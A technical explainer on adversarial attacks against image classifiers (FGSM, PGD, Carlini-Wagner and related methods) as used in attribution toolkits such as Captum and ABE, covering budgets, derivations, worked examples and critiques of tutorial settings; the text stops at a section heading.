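# Adversarial attacks in attribution toolkits: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AdvGAN and the transfer attacks

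## What the attacks do in an attribution toolkit

An attribution toolkit is a software library for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. The user supplies the model and an input, such as a photograph, and the toolkit scores each feature of the input (for a photograph, each pixel value) by how much it contributed to the model's output. The full set of scores is called the attribution, and for images it is usually shown as a heatmap.

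Some of these toolkits also contain adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to the input that alters the model's prediction. The attacks come from security research, but people who work on attribution use them to test whether a prediction survives small changes to the input, to test whether the explanation survives them, or to compute an attribution from the steps of the attack. Much of the same code can serve all three purposes, so the results are easy to confuse.

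### A classifier and its gradients

To a classifier, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list x of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. From this list the classifier computes one number per class. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, set out the usual notation in their guide to ART, a general library of attacks from IBM. They write Z(x) for the raw numbers, which they call logits, and turn them into class probabilities with the softmax function:

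$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. It is also the one with the highest logit, because softmax keeps the order.

A loss function measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log F_y(x), which is close to zero when the correct class has nearly all the probability and grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward zero. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input x to raise the loss. To find which changes raise it, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to x. This gradient consists of 3,072 slopes, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases slightly.

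### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Attribution methods use gradients too. A saliency map, one of the earliest examples, is the gradient of a class's output with respect to the input, so the pixels with the steepest slopes get the highest scores. *ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit of the same name, lists noise and vanishing gradients among the weaknesses of saliency maps. Softmax can make gradients vanish because the slope of a class probability F contains the factor F(1 − F). At a probability of 0.9997, that factor is about 0.0003, which shrinks the slopes for all pixels, including those that decided the prediction. Taking the gradient of the logit instead avoids this cause of vanishing gradients, but not the noise.

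Integrated gradients is a method that looks beyond the slope at a single point. The user picks a reference input x′, often an all-black image, and the program moves from it to the real image in a straight line, collecting gradients on the way:

$$A_j(x,x') = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here f is the single output being explained, such as the logit for one class, and A_j is the score of feature j. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the real input and the reference. This property is called completeness.

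Completeness lets the user check the scores. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the project page of the best-known toolkit of this kind, gives an example using a toy network with three input features. The features' scores are −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067, where a negative score means that the feature lowered the output. They sum to about −3.149, so the output must be lower by that amount at this input than at the all-zero reference. The program also returns the approximation error, here about 0.0000002. If the error is large, the user can reduce it by using more steps along the line.

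The check covers the arithmetic but not the choice of reference. A pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero against a black reference, because x_j − x′_j is zero, even if the pixel's blackness is what matters. Zhu and colleagues' main complaint about integrated gradients is that it depends on the reference, which is one reason they are interested in attacks.

### Adversarial examples and their budget

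An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to change the model's output. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker chose in advance, such as "ship" for an image of a truck.

The perturbation budget, written epsilon, limits the size of the change in some norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two can differ greatly for the same perturbation. For example, shifting all 3,072 values of a small image by 0.15 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.15 and an L2 norm of about 8.3. The pixel scale also matters, since a change of 0.15 is large when values run from 0 to 1 but invisible when they run from 0 to 255. The attacker also clips the perturbed input so that every value stays in the valid range.

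A model is robust at an input, for a given budget, if no change within the budget alters the predicted class. One successful attack within the budget shows that the model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because a better attack might have succeeded.

Attacks also differ in the access they require. A white-box attack uses the model's own gradients, while a black-box attack works without them. Nicolae and colleagues describe two black-box methods. The attacker can estimate gradients from the model's outputs alone, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model whose gradients are available and then try it on the victim model. Such a perturbation often fools the victim too, and the degree to which it does so is called its transferability. Zhu and colleagues use "black-box" mostly for attacks designed to transfer. These attacks use the surrogate's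 gradients instead of the victim's, but a user can also run them directly on the model under study.

### What Captum and ABE contain

Captum is an open-source library for models written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. Meta AI (2021) announced Captum's robustness tools with version 0.4, and the package index now lists version 0.9.0. The developers retired the Captum Insights component after version 0.8.0, but the documentation still includes the attacks.

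Captum's *Robustness* reference page describes two attacks and two measuring tools. FGSM, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, moves each pixel value once, by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD, Projected Gradient Descent, takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within the allowed distance from the original after each one. One of the tools, AttackComparator, applies a list of perturbations to the same inputs and reports a metric the user chooses. The list can include non-adversarial perturbations, such as a rotation or a blur. For random perturbations, the tool can repeat the attempt and keep the mean, best and worst results.

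The other tool, MinParamPerturbation, varies a single parameter, such as the width of a blur, and returns the smallest value it finds that makes the prediction wrong. It can try the values in order or use binary search. Binary search is faster, but it can miss the minimum if the prediction becomes incorrect at one value and correct again at a larger one.

ABE is also a PyTorch toolkit, with seventeen attribution methods and many more attacks than Captum. Zhu and colleagues name fourteen, including FGSM and PGD, which Captum also has. BIM, the Basic Iterative Method, applies FGSM repeatedly. C&W, the Carlini-Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and AdvGAN trains a second neural network to produce perturbations. The other nine (MIM, DIM, TIM, SINIM, SSA, NAA, SIA, GRA and MIG) are transfer attacks, which are designed to produce perturbations that also fool models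 other than the one that supplied the gradients. Users can run the attack module on its own to test robustness, but the paper's results for it all concern the quality of heatmaps.

General attack libraries include some of the same attacks. Torchattacks, another PyTorch library, supplies FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and versions of MIM, DIM, TIM and SINIM. Version 1.0.0 of ART had the first four. ART has since grown considerably, and Catal and Günther (2024), in *AdvSecureNet*, counted 60 attacks in it in June 2024. They compared seven libraries and classed only ART and their own as actively maintained.

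Someone who only wants to know how easily a model breaks is therefore probably better off with ART than with Captum's two attacks. The reason to include attacks in an attribution toolkit is that they share a model and interface with the attribution methods, so a user can combine the two.

### One truck, three uses

Captum's robustness tutorial uses a single small image of a truck from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The classifier is a simple network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. It assigns the unmodified image a truck probability of 0.9997.

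The tutorial mostly tests the prediction. It applies several perturbations to the truck image and repeats the comparison on 505 test images. The FGSM budget is 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | Truck probability, one image | Accuracy, 505 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9997 | 57.2% |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 3 | 0.9996 | 52.1% |
| Random rotation up to 30 degrees, mean of 100 attempts | 0.8830 | 48.6% |
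| Random rotation up to 30 degrees, worst of 100 attempts | 0.1925 | 7.5% |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.15 | 0.0424 | 3.0% |

One gradient step lowers the predicted probability of "truck" from near certainty to about 4% and raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.0003 to about 3.16. A single random rotation lowers accuracy by less than nine percentage points, but when each image is scored on the worst of a hundred rotations, the damage is nearly as great as from FGSM. Searching for a bad case is a large part of what distinguishes an attack from a random change. The network misclassifies over 40% of clean images, so it is a demonstration model, and its collapse under attack is weak evidence about better models.

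The tutorial also uses a targeted PGD attack to make the network classify the truck as a ship. However, the code mistakenly gives PGD the raw image, with values from 0 to 1, when the network expects values from −1 to 1. The attack therefore starts from a pale, low-contrast truck, and the tutorial does not report the network's prediction for that image before the attack. The blur result is cleaner. MinParamPerturbation finds that a kernel size of 7 is enough to change the prediction from truck to car.

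The tutorial uses attribution only to guide another perturbation. The code removes each 4-by-4-pixel square of the picture and scores it by the effect on the output. It then blacks out pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, until the prediction fails. By the tool's count, this takes 304 of the 1,024 pixels, and the prediction changes from truck to frog. The blacked-out areas include the front of the truck, which is encouraging, but also some of the background. It is hard to judge whether 304 is a good result for the attribution without a count for pixels removed at random. A picture full of black squares is also unlike anything in the training data, so the squares themselves may have contributed to the frog prediction.

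To test the explanation, the user computes a heatmap for the clean picture of the truck, changes the picture slightly, and compares the new heatmap with the first. Suppose the high scores first lie on the cab. An explanation attack succeeds if it finds a nearly identical picture that the model still classifies as "truck" with about the same probability, but whose high scores lie on the background. As supplied, Captum's FGSM and PGD do not search for such a picture, because their loss function takes the model's outputs and the labels but no heatmap.

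The FGSM picture from the table would be useless for this experiment, since its prediction has changed. An attribution explains the output for one particular input, so when the output changes, a faithful attribution should change too. By completeness, integrated gradients scores for the class "truck" sum to the picture's truck logit minus that of the reference image. The truck logit is 13.05 for the clean picture and −0.07 for the attacked one, and the reference is the same for both, so the sum must fall by 13.12. If the two heatmaps were identical, at least one of them would be wrong. Some users instead explain whichever class the model predicts. The two heatmaps then concern different classes, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

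Even when an attack leaves the predicted class unchanged, the logits can change a lot, and the network may depend on different pixels in the original and perturbed images. A changed heatmap is therefore evidence against the explanation only to the extent that the model's behaviour stayed the same.

To compute an attribution rather than run a test, the program starts at the clean truck image and takes the steps of an attack. At each step, it multiplies the change in every pixel value by the gradient at that point and adds the product to the pixel's running score. Zhu and colleagues call the rule that chooses each change the update method, and an attack can serve as that rule. If the program took small steps from the clean truck to the FGSM image, using gradients of the truck logit, the scores would sum to roughly −13.12. The heatmap would divide the fall in the truck logit among the pixels,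 with the most negative scores on the pixels whose changes lowered the logit the most.

Zhu and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that two almost identical inputs with different outputs single out the features that separate the classes, whereas a black image differs from a truck nearly everywhere. This is a fair objection to the black reference, but an attack may change faint patterns that no person would connect with trucks. The heatmap therefore shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to near this picture, and these may not be the pixels that make it a truck. An attack that fools more images is also not necessarily a better update method. Zhu and colleagues judge the method by insertion and deletion scores, which track the model's confidence as the highest-scored pixels are added to a blank image or removed from the full one. The change of prediction that spoiled the comparison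 of heatmaps is not a problem here, because there is only one heatmap, and it is for the clean truck.

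## Setting the budget and running FGSM and PGD

FGSM, BIM and PGD take the perturbation budget as an input, so the user has to choose a norm and an epsilon before running them. This choice largely decides the result, since almost any model fails under a large enough budget and passes under a tiny one.

### Choosing the norm and converting epsilon

An L-infinity budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an L2 budget caps the change to the image as a whole, so the attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. For CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) uses 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, following RobustBench, a benchmark for robust classifiers. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the L2 budget allows a change of 0.5 in a single value, or of about 0.009 (2.3 grey levels out of 255) in each of the image's 3,072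 values.

Epsilon is easy to misread because it is measured on the scale of the values the attack changes. Captum's tutorial attacks the truck with an epsilon of 0.16. The code first converts the image's values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5. The subtraction doesn't affect the difference between the clean and attacked images, but the division doubles it. An epsilon of 0.16 is therefore 0.08 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 20/255. This is two and a half times the usual 8/255, which would be 0.063 in the tutorial's units. A reader who overlooked the normalisation would put the budget at 41/255.

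The rule is to multiply epsilon by the standard deviation the code divided by, and it works for L2 budgets too. Rescaling also accounts for the epsilon of 0.007 that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM. They equate 0.007 with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, but one grey level is only 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GoogLeNet's inputs must span a range of nearly 2.

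Many models divide red, green and blue by different standard deviations, so a single epsilon on the normalised values allows a different change in each colour. The valid range also differs by colour, but Captum's attacks take only one lower and one upper bound. The simplest fix is to put the normalisation inside the function that Captum treats as the model. The attack then works on unnormalised pixel values, and bounds of 0 and 1 suit all three colours. The user has to set these bounds because Captum's defaults are infinite and the attack would otherwise produce impossible pixel values.

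Choosing epsilon requires judgement about people as much as models, since the attacked image should still deserve its original label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept epsilon to 16/255 or less on ImageNet photographs because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the attacked digits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label reliably. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that researchers justify the bound they place on the attack and report accuracy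 on clean images alongside accuracy under attack.

A test of explanations usually needs a smaller budget than a test of predictions, because the heatmaps for the original and perturbed inputs are comparable only while the prediction stays the same. Captum's MinParamPerturbation can find the smallest tested epsilon at which FGSM makes the prediction fail. The user can then compare heatmaps at budgets below that value, checking the prediction each time.

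### Why FGSM uses the sign of the gradient

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the clean input x, and δ for the change the attacker makes. For a small change, the first-order expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no δ_i exceeds epsilon in size. The limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The term g_i δ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size epsilon, and it then equals ε|g_i|. The best change and the resulting rise in the loss are therefore

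$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The last quantity is epsilon times the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute slopes). Zhu and colleagues use the same derivation to justify attacks as update methods, and add that the sign step is fair because every feature moves by the same amount. However, the features move equally because the limit is on the L-infinity norm, and an L2 limit leads to a different step.

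Suppose a linear model has four features, weights w = (0.5, −2.0, 0.1, 1.0) and bias 0.3, and a positive logit means that it picks the correct class. The input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) has a logit of 0.3, so the model classifies it correctly. With an epsilon of 0.1, FGSM moves each feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, to (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4). The logit falls by 0.1 × (0.5 + 2.0 + 0.1 + 1.0) = 0.36 to −0.06, so the model is now wrong.

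| Change to the input | Largest change to one feature | L2 length | Logit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 0.100 | 0.200 | −0.060 |
| Proportional to the gradient, largest change 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| Proportional to the gradient, L2 length 0.2 | 0.174 | 0.200 | −0.159 |

A step in proportion to the gradient leaves most of an L-infinity budget unused, because only the feature with the steepest slope moves the full distance. Under an L2 limit, the gradient is the best direction to step in, but here that step changes the second feature by 0.174, which exceeds the L-infinity limit. Choosing at random whether to move each feature up or down by 0.1 usually fails, since only two of the sixteen combinations make this model wrong.

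The figure of 0.36 is exact because the logit is linear. The cross-entropy loss is nonlinear even in this model, so the first-order formula only approximates its increase. The formula predicts 0.153, but the loss rises by 0.169, from 0.554 to 0.724. The sign step still raises the loss as much as the budget allows, since a lower logit always means a higher loss.

The effect is much stronger in images because they have many features. Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM changes a linear model's output by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average magnitude. With 3,072 features, weights of magnitude 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, FGSM changes the output by about 3.1. Random noise is a weak attack because most of its effects cancel, so random signs typically change the same output by about 0.06.

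Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. At an epsilon of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They note that the perturbation, which is just the sign of the weights, does not look related to 3s and 7s to a person. FGSM also changes a decisive pixel and a nearly irrelevant one by the same amount, so the perturbation cannot be read as a heatmap of pixel importance.

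### How far the linear estimate holds

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and FGSM's success on real networks seemed to support this explanation. At the same epsilon of 0.25, a more complex network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Later measurements are evidence against the linear account as a description of whole attack steps. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their output is a linear function of the input within each region of the input space. If the account were right, a clean input and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the network is more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

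Kurakin and colleagues' results on ImageNet fit this finding. They attacked another image classifier, Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation images. With a budget of 2/255, FGSM roughly halved the share of images whose top prediction was right. Raising the budget to 32/255 made little further difference. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports a similarly narrow range of FGSM error rates on ImageNet over the same budgets, 63% to 69%. If the loss kept rising in proportion to epsilon, sixteen times the budget should have done far more damage, so the best direction at the clean image is evidently a poor choice farther from it.

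Captum's FGSM follows the formula. For a targeted attack, the user passes the desired class, and the code subtracts the sign step instead of adding it. A mask restricts the attack to chosen pixels, for example those outside the object. Captum does not change a pixel whose slope is below one millionth, so the attack can stall on a very confident model. The default loss is minus the logarithm of the model's output, which suits a model that returns probabilities. The tutorial keeps this default although its network returns logits, so the attack on the truck lowers the truck logit without taking the other nine classes into account. Passing cross-entropy loss, as the tutorial does for PGD, avoids the mismatch.

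### From one step to many

BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, recomputes the gradient on the way. It starts at the clean image, takes a sign step of size α, clips the result to within epsilon of the original, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

If PGD starts with a pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and the slope stays positive, the pixel moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, but clipping returns it to 108. If the slope then changes sign because the other pixels have also moved, the next step takes the pixel back to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel to 108 in a single step and stopped.

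In Kurakin and colleagues' comparison, BIM fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM at budgets below 48/255, using finer perturbations that left the image recognisable. They also designed a targeted variant that aims for the class the network considers least likely, because they wanted more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. This variant turned most correct predictions into errors even at small budgets.

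PGD uses the same update but replaces the clipping with a projection. The projection returns the nearest point within the budget, which for the L-infinity norm is the point that clipping gives. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" in its name is a misnomer, as Cevher (2024) notes in *Mathematics of Data*. In practice, Mądry and colleagues added a random start within the budget. The user can restart the attack from other points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

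Captum's L-infinity PGD is BIM unless the user enables the random start, which is off by default. Each iteration takes one step with Captum's own FGSM, projects the result onto the budget, and then clips it to the valid pixel range.

The total length of the steps must be at least epsilon for the attack to reach the limit of its budget from the clean image. The table converts some published settings to grey levels, and its last column divides the total step length by epsilon. A value below 1 would mean that the steps were too short. The tutorial's row uses the 0 to 1 scale because its code gives PGD the raw image.

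| Setting | Epsilon | Step | Number of steps | Total length ÷ epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 76.5 | 2.55 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, stronger attack | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Captum's tutorial, CIFAR-10 | 33.2 | 5.1 | 7 | 1.08 |

With the tutorial's settings, a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, so the attack has almost no room to correct itself. For longer runs, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes over 150 iterations with ten random starts, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A step size of epsilon/10 worked best on average in L-infinity, and epsilon/4 was best or close to best in L2. These are reasonable first settings, though it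 is worth trying more than one on a different model.

The L2 version needs a different projection. If the change is longer than epsilon, the program shrinks every component by the same factor. A change of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so under a budget of 0.25 it becomes (0.15, 0.2). The step should also be the steepest one for the norm in question, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes as the usual practice. In L2 this means following the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

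For L2 attacks, Captum changes the projection but keeps the sign step. In the four-feature example, its L2 attack with a budget of 0.2 would lower the logit by 0.36, while the best L2 step lowers it by 0.459. More iterations would not close the gap, because a linear model's gradient is constant and every step goes in the same direction. The step size also sets the change to each pixel value rather than the L2 length of the step. On a small colour image, a sign step of 0.02 has an L2 length of about 1.1, more than the entire usual L2 budget. Another library is probably a better choice for a strong L2 attack.

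### The min-max problem behind PGD

Mądry and colleagues treat attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss while the model's weights θ stay fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. If the true worst-case loss at an input is small enough, no allowed change can fool the model there. FGSM estimates the inner maximum using a single linear approximation of the loss, while PGD searches more thoroughly.

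PGD can miss the true maximum because a neural network's loss has many local peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will find much higher peaks, though they concede that isolated ones may exist. Restarts are still worthwhile. On their robust MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps and 89.3% under the worst of 20 runs of 100 steps.

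The peaks were similar in height but about as far apart as random points in the budget would be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Two runs of PGD on the same picture can therefore do similar damage with almost unrelated patterns, which is a reason for caution when interpreting a perturbation.

The same paper shows how misleading FGSM can be on its own. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255:

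| Training images | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |

The network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but fails completely under PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network learned to recognise them. A high score under FGSM is therefore weak evidence of robustness until a stronger attack confirms it. The PGD-trained network withstands both attacks but loses 13 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

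### Average and worst case in Captum's tutorial

In the tutorial's AttackComparator run, random rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 48.6% on average and to 7.5% in the worst of 100 attempts. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.15 lowered it to 3.0%.

For each image, Captum keeps the mean, minimum and maximum of the metric over all attempts, then averages each over the images. The worst-case figure of 7.5% therefore counts only the images that the network gets right on all 100 rotations. The best-case figure of 87.5% counts those it gets right on at least one. So for 80% of the images, the network is right at some angles and wrong at others, which the average of 48.6% barely shows.

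The truck is one of these images. The network classified 99 of its 100 rotations correctly, but the single failure makes its worst-case score zero. If the true failure rate is 1%, the network has a 90% chance of classifying 10 random rotations all correctly, but only a 37% chance with 100. A worst-case score from random attempts therefore can't be interpreted without the number of attempts. The average does not have this problem, and it is the better guide to ordinary use, where nobody chooses the angle.

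Trying many angles is a sound way to search for the worst rotation. A hundred random angles cover a 60-degree range with average gaps of about 0.6 degrees, so the worst of them is probably close to the worst possible. Gradients are less useful here. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), which found the same wide gap between random and worst-case rotations and shifts, attributes the failure of gradient-based search to the uneven loss surface. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a plain grid search finds the most failures. Grid search is practical here because a rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters. It is impractical for 3,072 pixel values, where FGSM's single gradient is more effective than any realistic number of random tries.

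No common scale relates 30 degrees to an epsilon of 0.15, so the 3.0% and the 7.5% do not show that FGSM is the greater danger. An epsilon of 0.15 is about 19/255 here, more than twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. A fairer test would measure accuracy at several budgets, including 8/255.

Two settings can distort such a comparison, the order of the transforms and the choice of metric. The tutorial applies FGSM after normalisation, so epsilon refers to the −1 to 1 scale, but it applies rotation and blur before normalisation. The tool also does not account for whether high or low values of the metric are worse, so the worst case is the minimum for accuracy but the maximum for loss. To use the tool for PGD with restarts, the user has to turn on the random start, since otherwise every attempt gives the same image.

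### What the two attacks add to a test of explanations

FGSM is a quick first check. It needs one gradient computation per image, about as much as a saliency map, so a user can run it over a whole test set at several small budgets. For each image whose predicted class stays the same and whose class probability barely moves, the user compares the heatmaps from before and after the attack. A large change in some of these heatmaps is reason to look closer. If none of them changes much, the result is only mildly reassuring, because FGSM tests one point per budget, and that point is selected to raise the loss rather than to change the heatmap.

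PGD is a better check on whether the prediction is stable. If a strong PGD attack with restarts cannot change the class within the budget, the user has some grounds for comparing heatmaps for inputs within that budget, though the output can still shift without a change of class. This form of PGD still searches for a wrong prediction rather than a different heatmap.

PGD also produces a sequence of intermediate images, which FGSM does not. Captum returns only the last one, but PGD is repeatable with the random start turned off, so running it from the original image with one step, then two, then three gives each image in turn. For seven steps, this takes 28 gradient computations instead of 7. Feeding each result back in for one more step would take only 7, but each call would centre the budget on its own starting image, so the total change could exceed epsilon.

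With these images, the user can see whether the truck probability or the heatmap changes first. If the heatmap's high scores move off the cab while the truck logit and probability hardly change, the explanation is less stable than the model's output.

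## Finding the smallest change with the Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, meaning it looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It gives the user a distance for each image and doesn't require choosing an epsilon, whereas FGSM and PGD look for a change within a fixed epsilon.

One run of the attack gives the model's accuracy at every budget, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. For an L2 budget of 0.5, the user counts the correctly classified images whose distance is above 0.5. The same distances can be used for 0.25 or any other budget. Each distance is an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model, since a better attack might find a smaller one.

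### The objective and its loss

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, want the smallest δ for which the model assigns x + δ to a target class t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't handle the condition on the class directly, because the predicted label jumps from one class to another. They replace it with a penalty f, weighted by a constant c:

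$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The penalty f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. If the truck logit is the highest at 13 and the ship logit is 4, f is 9 for the target "ship". With the confidence parameter κ at zero, f reaches its minimum when the ship logit equals the highest other logit. After that, only the distance term matters, and it moves the image back toward the original, so the result lies almost on the decision boundary. With κ at 5, the attack continues until the ship logit is 5 above the highest other logit, which requires a larger change to the image. For an untargeted attack, f is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

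Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST. With random target classes, cross-entropy always succeeded, but its changes were 25% larger than those from the logit difference (4.35 against 3.47 in L2). Three penalties that used class probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images. Probabilities work poorly because their slopes are tiny at a confidently classified image and steep near the boundary, so a constant c large enough to change the image at the start is far too large later on.

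### Keeping pixels in range and choosing c

To keep each pixel valid, the attack optimises a new variable w in place of δ:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. A w of −0.693 gives a pixel value of 0.2, a w of 0 gives 0.5, and a w of −3 gives 0.0025. The optimiser can then run without clipping. Clipping interferes with methods that carry momentum from one step to the next, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner used. The change of variables matters less than the penalty, though. In the same MNIST test, clipping after each step gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 with tanh.

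If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never crosses the boundary, while if c is too large, the first steps move sharply toward the target class, possibly by a longer route than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works, rerunning the whole optimisation at each value. A single c would not work well for all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best value on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

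Some implementations skip the search for c. Torchattacks uses a fixed c of 1 and 50 steps by default, and according to its documentation, the search would take too long. Its output may be a good adversarial example, but the length of the change is a poor estimate of the smallest change needed.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear model has two classes, and the correct class leads by 2 logits. The difference between the two classes' weights is (3, −2, 1, 1, 1), which has an L2 length of √16 = 4. Moving the input a distance r in the steepest direction narrows the gap by 4r, so the smallest L2 change that closes it is 2/4 = 0.5. This change is −0.125 times the weight difference, or (−0.375, 0.25, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125). The classes then tie, and moving any further in the same direction changes the prediction.

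For the L-infinity norm, the best change is an FGSM step, which lowers the gap by epsilon times the L1 norm of the weight difference. The L1 norm is 8 here, so the smallest change is 2/8 = 0.25. A third option is to change as few features as possible. Here, changing the first feature alone is enough if it has room to fall by 0.667.

| Quantity kept smallest | L2 length | Largest change to one feature | Features changed |
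|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length | 0.500 | 0.375 | 5 |
| Largest change | 0.559 | 0.250 | 5 |
| Number of features | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |

The L2 distance does not determine the L-infinity distance. If the same length of 4 were spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, the smallest L2 change would still be 0.5, but the smallest L-infinity change would be about 0.009.

The example also shows why the attack fails when c is below a threshold. At distance r, the untargeted objective with κ = 0 is r² + c(2 − 4r) until the gap closes, and this is lowest at r = 2c. With c at 0.1, the optimiser stops at a distance of 0.2, where the correct class still leads by 1.2 logits. It reaches the boundary only when c is at least 0.25. In a linear model, raising c further gives the same answer, but in real networks it can make the change larger. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test, the attack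 rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. Setting κ to 1 in the example raises the distance to 0.75 and the threshold for c to 0.375.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

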